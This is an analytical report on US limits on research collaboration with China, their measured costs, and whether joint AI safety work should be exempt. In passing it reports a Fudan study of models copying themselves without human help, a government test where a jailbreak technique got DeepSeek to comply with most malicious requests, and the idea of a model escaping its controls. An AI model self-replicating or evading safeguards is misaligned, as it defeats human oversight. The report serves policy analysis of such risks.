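On August 20, 2018, the NIH director, Francis Collins, wrote to ask American universities to look into foreign influence and undisclosed funding. By July 2021 the investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 percent of the disclosed cases concerned China. Jia and colleagues studied what happened to scientists with Chinese partners, a much larger group, most of whom NIH never investigated.

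Before 2019, the affected scientists' citations followed a similar trend to the comparison group's. They then fell behind, and the loss was no greater at universities with publicly reported investigations than elsewhere. This suggests that scientists reacted to the general threat, not just to investigations at their own university. The affected scientists did not make up for lost Chinese collaborations by working more with scientists in other countries.

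The team also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with China. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed a laboratory. Others had lost access to Chinese equipment or to a source of good graduate students. *How U.S.-China Tensions Have Hurt American Science* (Mazzocco and Mei, 2022) quotes one who said that university administrators would not process requests to travel to China, even though the research had nothing to do with national security.

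The fall in citations is harder to interpret than the small fall in papers. The work may have become worse, or other scientists may have avoided citing people with Chinese ties, and Jia and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The affected scientists were also far more prominent before 2019. Papers they published in a given year before then drew an average of 384 citations, against 114 for the comparison group. Reweighting the groups to make them more alike barely changed the result, but could adjust only for differences the team had measured.

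Scientists counted as affected if they had even one paper with a Chinese co-author, so the average includes many people with slight ties. Those with closer ties lost more. The loss was also larger in fields where U.S.-China papers were more common, such as materials engineering and nanotechnology. When a field's share of such papers was four percentage points higher, its loss was about six points greater. This is consistent with Wagner's finding that dual-use fields kept more of their foreign partners, because a field can keep most of its collaborations while the Americans involved lose citations.

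The study cannot fully separate the effect of the NIH investigations from that of the China Initiative, which began less than three months later. The loss was larger in fields that depend more on NIH money, which suggests the investigations contributed, but the estimate is best read as their combined effect.

### Funding and changes of topic

Li and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese partners lost federal money in particular. Their funding from all sources fell by 10.8 percent relative to the comparison group, but this loss was smaller and statistically less certain than the federal one. They were also somewhat more likely to stop publishing, with 92 percent still active at the end of 2021, compared with 95 percent of the comparison group.

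Grants to these scientists may have fallen because agencies turned more of them down or because some stopped applying, as many Chinese-origin scientists told survey researchers they wanted to do. The cause matters for policy because an agency could correct a biased review process more easily than it could persuade frightened people to apply.

Many scientists changed subjects. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics after federal agents arrested him in January 2021 and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. Across the sample, scientists who kept their old topics had a significant loss of federal funding compared with similar scientists without Chinese ties, while those who changed topics did not. This may be because scientists who can move easily into a new subject are also better at winning grants,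 rather than because changing topics protected them.

The protection disappeared in what Li and colleagues call high-risk fields, including particle physics, nanotechnology and sensors, where scientists who changed topics lost even more. These fields resemble the ones that government reports treat as sensitive, so the finding suggests the pressure was worse there. But the team defined a field as high-risk if an above-average share of its scientists had stopped publishing. Some of the bad results in those fields may therefore come from how the team classified the fields.

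### What Chinese researchers lost

Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" to mean all the restrictions on joint research that Washington introduced in 2018, including the NIH investigations. Their design has an advantage over the American studies because both of their groups worked in China, so changes in Chinese funding or publishing rules should have affected both. However, the restrictions may have indirectly affected the comparison group too, if Chinese researchers who lost American partners competed for European ones.

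Affected researchers did not find equal replacements and ended up with less accomplished co-authors. The loss was greatest for the most productive researchers, those in fields that Americans dominated, and those whose American partners had led the work. The estimated loss was as large as if each joint paper had depended entirely on its American author, which is four times the quarter of a paper that might be expected from one of four authors.

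Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that without the restrictions, China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. Its total number of papers was only about 4 percent lower than it would have been. They call the national effect modest because Chinese science kept growing, but 12,000 top papers in a year is a substantial loss. The estimate is uncertain because it extends the results for one group of researchers to the whole country. The team also notes that a similar 2024 study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect on individual researchers.

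Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found little or no decline among researchers in China who had relied on American science. This is compatible with the result from Aghion and colleagues, who studied people who had written papers with Americans, while Flynn and colleagues studied people who had cited American papers. Chinese scientists could still read American journals after 2018, but some of them lost their American co-authors.

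This supports the claim that scientists gain something from working together that they can't get from reading the results, which is one part of the case for limits by partner. It does not show that what they gain is dangerous.

### Fear and the decision to stay away

Flynn and colleagues also studied students, using 129,223 résumés of people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who came were 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The résumés came from a website where academics choose whether to post them, and the team inferred ethnicity from names, so the sample is not fully representative.

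Visa refusals do not seem to explain the fall. The State Department shortened some visas for Chinese students in sensitive subjects in 2018, but earlier research cited by Flynn and colleagues found no rise in the refusal rate. The fall began around 2016, when Donald Trump was campaigning against China and before most of the new rules, and was steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states. Among scientists already in the United States, the effects extended to ethnically Chinese people from third countries and to people with no professional ties to China. Those working in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive and were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing.

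Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility contributed more to the decline than formal rules did. If they are right, the rules do not explain the whole decline, and repealing them would not be enough to reverse it. A limit on a few fields could also discourage people in unrelated fields if they took it as a sign that they were unwelcome.

Surveys of scientists point the same way. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, questioned 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Their answers included:

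- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 65 percent worried about collaborating with China.
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45 percent of those who had received federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.
- 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

Of the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66 percent feared that their Chinese collaborations would make them suspects. Clearer forms and a way to correct honest mistakes might therefore have prevented some of the harm without weakening the disclosure rules.

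These percentages are probably too high. Xie and colleagues conducted the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and did not use a random sample. They warn that people who felt harmed were more likely to answer and that respondents may have exaggerated. Two other surveys had similar results, but they could have the same bias.

In 2021, Lee and Li surveyed 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16 percent had ended or suspended a collaboration earlier than planned, most often to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative. That share is considerable, but much smaller than the 65 percent who reported worry in the later survey.

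Fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to estimate how many Chinese-origin scientists moved from the United States to China. By 2018, the annual number of junior scientists moving was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and by 2021 it had risen to five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. The China Initiative may have accelerated the trend but did not start it. The scientists who returned were a very small share of those in the United States.

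NIH later acknowledged some of the harm. Its director, Monica Bertagnolli, said that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a column on health research.

### The pandemic and China's own policies

COVID-19 disrupted laboratories and travel soon after the American measures began, so it could explain part of the fall in joint work, but not its beginning. Jia and colleagues saw losses in 2019, and the students Flynn and colleagues studied had all enrolled by that year. Removing papers about COVID-19 did not change the result for life scientists. *Changes in co-publication patterns* also concluded that political tension mattered more than the pandemic.

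The losses in 2020 and 2021 are harder to separate from the effects of the pandemic. China kept its borders almost closed for longer than most countries, so an American with a partner in Shanghai faced more disruption than one with a partner in Munich. Both American studies use people with partners outside China as their comparison groups, so their estimates may include some of the pandemic's effect. This is less of a problem for the Chinese study, because both of its groups faced the same border restrictions.

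China's government also made changes that could reduce joint papers even without American limits. These changes would affect American researchers with Chinese partners more than those with German partners. Since 2008, China's Thousand Talents Program had recruited scientists from abroad, some of whom did not disclose their Chinese salaries to American funders. In March 2020, the government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, and in 2021 it adopted the Data Security Law.

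Evidence from studies with different designs still points to a decline specific to collaboration with the United States. Before 2018, the shares of Chinese papers with American and with European co-authors were both rising. Aghion and colleagues found that the American share then fell sharply while the European share kept growing. The pandemic or a general Chinese turn inward should have reduced both shares.

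### Evidence on security benefits

No study has measured whether these limits reduced harmful transfer. ASPI concludes that research security policies "are having an effect", but its evidence is the decline in co-authorship. That decline shows that scientists are working together less, but it would look the same if those who stopped were harmless.

The prosecutions are little help in judging how much was lost. The Justice Department brought 77 cases under the China Initiative, and only a small share included charges of economic espionage. Many involved scientists who had not fully disclosed Chinese affiliations or income. Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that investigators had found very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had reached China prematurely. Thorp, who edits the *Science* journals, was arguing for the program's closure. The lack of proven thefts is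 weak evidence that little was lost, since prosecutors can charge only what they detect, and much of what a visiting scientist learns is legal to take home.

The NIH investigations found omissions in grant applications. By 2020 at least 54 of the 189 scientists under investigation had reportedly lost their jobs. The publicity may have led other scientists to disclose their foreign ties more fully, which would be a gain, but none of the studies measured whether disclosure improved.

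Wagner's field data suggest that the limits missed their main target. She argues that scientists gave up their least valuable foreign ties and kept those at the frontier of their fields, which worry security officials most. The Select Committee's count of papers by Energy Department grantees and Chinese defense-linked institutions, which runs to 2025, also shows that such work continued after the first wave of limits.

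Evidence is mixed on whether scientists hid sensitive work by rewording their papers. Wagner found that "jamming" became about half as common in Chinese computer science papers while becoming far more common worldwide. But "drone" became seven times as common in the Chinese papers, a much steeper rise than elsewhere, which would be unlikely if scientists were trying to avoid attention. Her full list of dual-use terms rose by an average of 122 percent in Chinese papers and 86 percent worldwide.

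The closest thing to a measured benefit is the estimated loss of top Chinese papers. Someone who wants to slow Chinese science in general to preserve an American lead could count that as success. But Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the NIH investigations grew more slowly in both countries than elsewhere in the world, and the association was somewhat stronger for China. For research with mainly medical uses, it is hard to see how slower progress in both countries makes Americans safer.

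### China's other partners

China replaced some of the lost American collaboration. ASPI found that Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to eighth among China's most intensive research partners between 2005 and 2024. Pakistan had become seventh by 2019, largely through work on nanomaterials, and Iran and Belarus also moved up. These partners probably have less advanced knowledge to share than American universities do, which fits the finding that affected Chinese researchers ended up with weaker co-authors.

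Papers co-written by Chinese and European Union scientists now have more citation impact than those co-written by American and European scientists, according to Clarivate, a company that tracks scientific publications. Its figures cannot show how much of that work replaced collaboration with Americans, but they show that China still has capable partners. Italy, for example, has steadily increased its joint research with China since the early 2010s.

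Other allies also cut back on research with China. Funding from Britain's national research agency for joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. Australia's main research council cut funding for projects with collaborators in China from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. So the concern that allies would take America's place as China's research partners was only partly justified.

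Limits can also send knowledge to China by driving researchers out of the United States. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu announced in 2019 that he would leave the University of California, Los Angeles, for China, and he became dean of an AI institute at Peking University. China was already recruiting researchers like him, so the American limits may not have been the deciding factor. But a professor who moves to China takes far more knowledge there than one who co-writes a paper from Los Angeles, and any estimate of the limits' effect on security would have to subtract these losses from any gains.

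### Why the benefit is harder to measure than the cost

Researchers can use public databases to measure the harm that limits have done. They can count papers, citations, grants and departures for thousands of people and compare the results with those of similar people. The benefits are harder to measure because a successful limit prevents something, such as a sensor design reaching a Chinese weapons laboratory. Neither government would publish any evidence it had, because doing so would reveal what American agencies know about Chinese weapons or where China got its technology.

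The harm that limits are meant to prevent may also be rare but very large. If one joint project in 10,000 gave China an important military advantage, stopping that project could justify considerable losses elsewhere, but a study of average effects would probably miss the harm. The same argument could justify almost any restriction, so it needs some evidence of how likely such harm is. JASON could not provide that evidence in its 2019 study.

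Agencies could reduce the uncertainty without publishing secrets. They could report whether grantees' disclosures have become more complete, how many risky projects reviewers changed or stopped, and how often reviewers turned out to be wrong. Researchers with security clearances could sample past joint projects and check whether Chinese weapons programs used anything from them that was not in the published papers. If they also examined similar projects without American partners, they could estimate how much the collaboration contributed.

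## Should joint work on AI safety and security be exempt?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to find and reduce the harm they could do. AI security research aims to protect those systems from theft, tampering and misuse. American rules mostly treat both as ordinary AI research, so a limit on collaboration in AI would also cover them unless it included an exemption. Supporters of an exemption argue that Americans benefit when Chinese AI is safer. Opponents argue that the same work could make Chinese AI more capable.

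### Current rules for AI safety research

The 2024 protocol excludes critical and emerging technologies, which include AI safety tools as well as other AI. The February 2024 technologies list also names "AI assurance and assessment techniques", methods for checking whether a system is reliable.

The experts who drew up that list chose technologies because they matter to the United States, not because they are too dangerous to share, so the protocol excludes safety tools for being important. The exclusion covers only "development", so two agencies might still be able to study why AI models give false answers if an official were willing to approve the project.

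The protocol does not bind universities, so an American professor with private money can still write a paper on AI safety with a colleague in Beijing.

Among those who would limit research by field, only ITIF has explicitly asked for an AI safety exception, in its comments on the budget office's rule. Neither its March proposals nor Atkinson's Senate testimony included one, so it is hard to tell how firmly ITIF holds this view.

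Wagner and Simon provisionally grade AI red without an exception for safety, and their notes on how experts might divide the field do not mention safety. A project to stop chatbots from giving advice on weapons would therefore be red for now. Judging by their earlier suggestion about AI ethics, they would probably reopen some safety work.

Partner bans affect this field a good deal, because several Chinese organizations that work on AI safety are on U.S. lists.

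| Organization | Involvement in AI safety | Position on U.S. lists |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Tests whether AI models can copy themselves | Section 1286 list |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Tests whether models notice risks in what AI agents do | Section 1286 list |
| Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Holds talks with Brookings on military AI | Section 1286 list |
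| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Helped to host a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety | Entity List since March 2025 |
| Zhipu AI, a developer of language models | Signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 | Entity List since January 2025 |
| Peking University | Develops training methods that make models less harmful | On neither list |

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly released models could make working copies of themselves without human help. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. Anyone can read the paper, but an American team with a Defense Department grant could not use the money to repeat the experiment with the Fudan researchers.

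None of the main partner bans has an exemption for AI safety. The National Science Foundation's draft protects open international conferences and exchanges, which would probably cover a meeting of AI safety researchers but not a joint experiment. Under the budget office's rule, a political appointee could approve safety projects case by case. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would bar Americans from AI research and development with Chinese universities and companies, apparently including safety research.

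### What Americans gain from safer Chinese AI

A Chinese company can release a model that Americans download the same day. If a terrorist uses the model to help make a pathogen, the harm is the same whichever country trained it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute, gives this kind of misuse as one reason to engage with China. It also mentions crises that begin when an autonomous military system fails, and large accidents in parts of the world economy that rely on AI.

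In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. The center needed no Chinese help to run the test, because DeepSeek publishes its models. But the center could not fix the weakness, which a Chinese developer might have avoided by working on safeguards with American researchers.

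ITIF's exception seems to rest on the same mutual benefit. This is hard to reconcile with its position on batteries, where it would end even an equal exchange because the results help a Chinese industry. Safer AI also helps a Chinese industry, because hospitals and banks will pay more for a system they can rely on. To be consistent, ITIF would have to argue that preventing a disaster is worth some lost sales. That argument is reasonable, but it implies that mutual benefit can sometimes outweigh industrial rivalry, which ITIF otherwise denies.

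In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, some former American officials argue that talks on AI safety give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Americans who hear which failures worry Chinese engineers, for example, learn something about what Chinese systems can do. But Chinese officials would also learn about American systems.

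RAND adds that the United States could learn from China's experience regulating AI. By January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required companies to report some kinds of incident, while American officials were still debating how to design such a requirement. RAND also thinks engagement now may make cooperation possible later, because experts who have never met will struggle to work together in an emergency.

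An American company that believes its Chinese rivals skip safety tests has an excuse to skip them too, and Chinese companies can reason the same way about American ones. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. If researchers from both countries ran the same tests and published the results, companies would find the excuse harder to use.

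### What China could gain from the same work

RAND supports engagement but warns that many safety methods also make AI more capable. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more helpful, and a Chinese company could use it to make the model follow Communist Party ideology.

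A safer system may also encourage riskier use. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can lead people to drive faster. Chinese generals who do not trust an AI system will probably keep it away from weapons. If joint research made the system somewhat more reliable, they might deploy it while it could still fail, which would increase the danger to Americans.

Joint work can also expose secrets. To test the safeguards on an unreleased model, a visiting researcher has to learn what the model can do and how people have broken its defenses. The concern is greater for security research, because a company that explains how it guards its models tells potential thieves what to expect. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, has said that the Science and Technology Agreement gave Chinese scientists "all sorts of scientific and technical knowledge", according to Newsday.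 He was talking about the agreement as a whole, but he would presumably object to sharing AI safety methods too. Moolenaar's general position implies that he would oppose any joint safety work with institutions tied to the Chinese military.

Safety promises are also hard to check. A Chinese laboratory could take part in joint safety tests while a military laboratory ignored the results. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot easily find every copy of an AI model or see how its owners use it. ITIF argues that Beijing will not give up its goal of dominating strategic industries, whatever Washington asks. Applied to AI, that suggests China would keep a safety promise only while doing so required little sacrifice, though ITIF does not draw this conclusion itself.

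Chinese officials have grounds for similar doubts about the United States. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Where the objections are strong and where they are weak

The objection about promises is weaker against joint research than against an arms control agreement. If an American and a Chinese team find a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, the method will work for American companies even if no Chinese company adopts it. Chinese companies and the Communist Party also have their own reasons to want AI that obeys them. Trust matters more if the Chinese partners can withhold their best findings, but the American team can judge from their contributions whether they are doing so, and leave if they are.

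Supporters can also point out that Chinese scientists already read most American safety research. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers described a version of learning from human feedback in a 2017 paper that is free online, and a ban on co-authorship would not stop anyone from reading it. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of what Americans discover, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

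RAND's reply is persuasive for methods that companies keep secret, but much less so for methods that scientists are about to publish. Joint work on the latter would still transfer some knowledge, because co-authors teach each other things that papers leave out. In AI safety, these could include how to train a model efficiently.

The seatbelt argument is harder to answer because it applies even if no secrets leak and no promises are broken. Its strength depends on what Chinese commanders would do without the research. If they would wait for a reliable system, joint safety work could lead them to deploy it sooner. If competition with the United States would lead them to deploy an unreliable system anyway, Americans are better off if it fails less often. Neither RAND nor its critics have good evidence about which is more likely.

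RAND proposes starting with nontechnical subjects. Experts could compare risk management rules, agree on which model abilities should cause alarm, or discuss how to run a government safety institute. These talks would give away few technical secrets, but most of them would be about policy rather than joint research. RAND therefore supports engagement without supporting a broad exemption for joint technical work. It also judged in January 2025 that the United States clearly led China in technical safety. If that is still true, Americans would do more of the teaching in a joint laboratory project, and the case for an exemption would depend more on the value of safer Chinese systems than on what Americans learned.

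### When rivals shared nuclear safety technology

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because a rival's accident could start a war that neither side wanted. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when the United States helped its rivals secure their nuclear weapons. One technology he studied was the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without authorization.

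American engineers developed these locks around 1960, partly because the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries where someone might seize them. In December 1962, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea at a public symposium in Michigan. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to hear about the locks and build its own. They could not inspect Soviet warheads to check for locks, but sharing the idea had little downside and might prevent an unauthorized launch.

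Ding argues that sharing gets harder as the technology becomes more complex. An official can explain the idea of a coded lock in a speech, but a modern lock is built deep into the warhead, so an engineer who helps a rival install one might reveal how American warheads work or learn how the rival's do. Experts also have to pass on practical skills in person. Governments are more willing to take those risks when their scientists already know and trust one another.

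His cases fit this pattern. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons scientists had already begun to work together, and the United States gave Russia considerable help, including equipment to protect warheads on trains. It also considered sharing the locks with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after the September 2001 attacks, but decided against it both times. RAND, which applies the same history to AI, attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control over them, which is the seatbelt argument as originally applied to nuclear weapons.

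The Chinese case also shows how quickly contacts can end. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. In 1994, Los Alamos and other American weapons laboratories began exchanges with Chinese counterparts on arms control and ways to track nuclear material. The exchanges stopped at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

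The work resumed in a different form. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford program that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protection against nuclear terrorism. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing. The shared interest in nuclear security is as clear as in any field, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, reports that rivalry has since ended official engagement on it. Experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue that NTI helped organize.

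The nuclear history supports sharing simple safety ideas openly, even with a rival that nobody can inspect. It gives less support to joint technical work on advanced AI. Engineers can add a lock to a warhead without making its explosion larger, but AI developers often improve safety by changing how they train the whole model, which can also make it more useful. Cooperation is easier in AI in one respect, because researchers in both countries publish a great deal and already know each other's work, while governments kept nuclear designs secret from the start.

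Ding examined only a handful of cases, and they differed from one another in several ways. Russia in the 1990s was poor, friendly to Washington, and familiar to American scientists, so trust may not have been the main reason for sharing. Ding explains when governments share safety technology but does not show how many accidents the sharing prevented.

### Official talks since 2023

The two governments have talked about AI risks at several meetings since 2023.

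| Meeting | Result |
|---|---|
| November 2023, California | President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI |
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials exchanged views on AI risks but issued no joint statement |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | The two governments agreed to start a new round of talks |
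| September 2026, United States | Officials held an AI session during trade talks, and Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The Geneva meeting was the only one of its kind under Biden. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. They did not agree on a second meeting. The Lima statement was more specific, but neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system, so each has to trust that the other is complying.

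Talks resumed through a trade channel. China's Commerce Ministry announced in September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments set up a separate AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI. Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for incidents, but neither defines an incident. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

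Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI models. If that happens, it will be the closest the governments have come to joint safety research. It would also be in tension with the 2024 protocol, which excludes the development of AI assessment techniques. Officials can probably avoid the conflict because the dialogue takes place outside the Science and Technology Agreement and explaining an existing test differs from developing a new one.

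Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the summit that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American companies had to keep their lead in AI as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That same week, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The administration evidently sees no contradiction in discussing risks with China while trying to slow its AI industry, and ITIF's proposed exception follows the same logic.

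These talks have produced promises and channels of communication, but no joint research. The channels could still help researchers. If a Chinese laboratory reported that a model had escaped its controls, American scientists would want to reproduce the failure, and they would need permission to work with the people who had seen it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What scientists have done outside government

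Scientists have held their own meetings, usually without officials in charge. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started them with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two prominent computer scientists at Tsinghua. The first four meetings each ended with a public statement:

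- In October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England, the scientists called for coordinated work on AI safety research and regulation.
- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone to build weapons of mass destruction.
- In Venice in September 2024, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on how countries could verify each other's safety claims.
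- In Shanghai in July 2025, they urged developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them, and governments to agree on red lines that they could verify.

These statements show that leading scientists in both countries agree about many of the dangers. The participants spoke for themselves, so their governments may not agree. The scientists also chose to attend, so the meetings probably included few people who think the risks are exaggerated.

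Other dialogues have been more private. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. Brookings has held talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy since 2019, and in 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions. A glossary is a modest result for five years of talks, but negotiators who define the same word differently can easily misunderstand each other in a crisis.

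Some of these contacts have led to co-written papers. In May 2024, Bengio, Yao and other scientists published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* in *Science*, calling for more safety research and stronger government oversight. At a conference in Singapore the following year, researchers from both countries drew up a list of priorities for AI safety research. Both documents recommend research that others might do, but neither reports a joint experiment.

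The 2025 paper *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* came closer to joint research. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, an American AI safety group, wrote it with colleagues in several countries, including researchers at Fudan. It starts from the Beijing red line on self-improvement and proposes safeguards for companies that let AI systems do AI research. The paper is policy analysis rather than laboratory work, but it shows that the dialogues can lead to something more detailed than a statement.

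Ordinary university contacts have also produced joint work. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, from October 2023, reviewed research on making AI systems follow human intentions. A team at Peking University led it, with co-authors at institutions including Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California. Song-Chun Zhu, the computer scientist who had left Los Angeles for Beijing, was also a co-author. The survey summarized published studies, so Chinese developers probably learned little from it that they could not have read for themselves. It also gave English-speaking readers an account of the field by Chinese researchers, whose work Americans tend to overlook.

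An exemption that applied only to limits by field would protect a project like the Peking survey, because Peking University is not on the Section 1286 list or the Entity List. It would not help an American who wanted to use a Defense Department grant to write another paper with Clymer's co-authors at Fudan.

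## Which AI safety topics could be shared, and how an exemption could be written

An exemption for "AI safety research" would cover very different kinds of work, from agreeing on what counts as an accident to training a model to do what its users want. Depending on the work, a Chinese partner would learn almost nothing about building AI or a great deal. Two papers from 2025 examine which topics the two countries could work on together.

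### Rating topics by risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked what a country could lose by doing safety research with a rival. They considered four kinds of harm:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, when one country would rather have the new ability to itself.
- It could help the rival catch up.
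- It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks.
- It could give the partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then rated four areas where people had already proposed or begun international cooperation. "Infrastructure" here means the computers and software that researchers use for safety experiments.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Other secrets | Chance to do damage |
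|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols may be well suited to cooperation. They rated each area by reasoning from technical details and past cases, not by studying what partners had learned from real projects. They did not try to compare the benefits of each area. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution.

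They also did not rate interpretability or model training methods, where safety and capability are harder to separate. The low ratings therefore don't support an exemption for the whole field.

### Looking for common ground

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for subjects on which the United States and China already agree. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or the type of rule they discussed. They called the overlap strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

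They found strong overlap on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, consulting outside groups, and using AI to improve safety. Overlap was moderate on dangerous abilities, cybersecurity, interpretability and most kinds of testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

Dangerous abilities are rated moderate, although American and Chinese institutions disagree about how to assess them. The test in American documents was whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than the internet already does. A Chinese state-linked institute treated hazardous chemicals in its tests as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft but removed the mention from a later one.

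Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the governments discuss which dangerous abilities to test for, and that standards bodies handle ordinary product safety. But much of the American evidence is out of date because it came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. An earlier version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, left out topics that seemed too sensitive, so the recommendations favor easy subjects.

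China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that the two governments are further apart on AI governance than at any time in the past decade, citing Trump's 2025 plan to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. This seems too gloomy given the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, although the governments can talk about a danger without agreeing on how to test for it.

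Officials can agree to test whether models help with biological weapons without showing each other the test questions. The two 2025 papers can therefore both be right about evaluations, though one recommends talks about them and the other describes them as relatively risky.

Later work has adopted these ideas more than tested them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, cites Bucknall and colleagues in describing safety research as often an "area of mutual interest". It compares such research to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, and adds thresholds for unacceptable risk to the list of promising topics. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, so the idea has support inside competing companies. However, Mindermann, Bucknall and Bengio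 worked on both documents, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Verification, protocols and incident reports

Verification research develops ways to check another party's claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used. An inspector confirms a particular claim and ideally learns nothing else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries similarly let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

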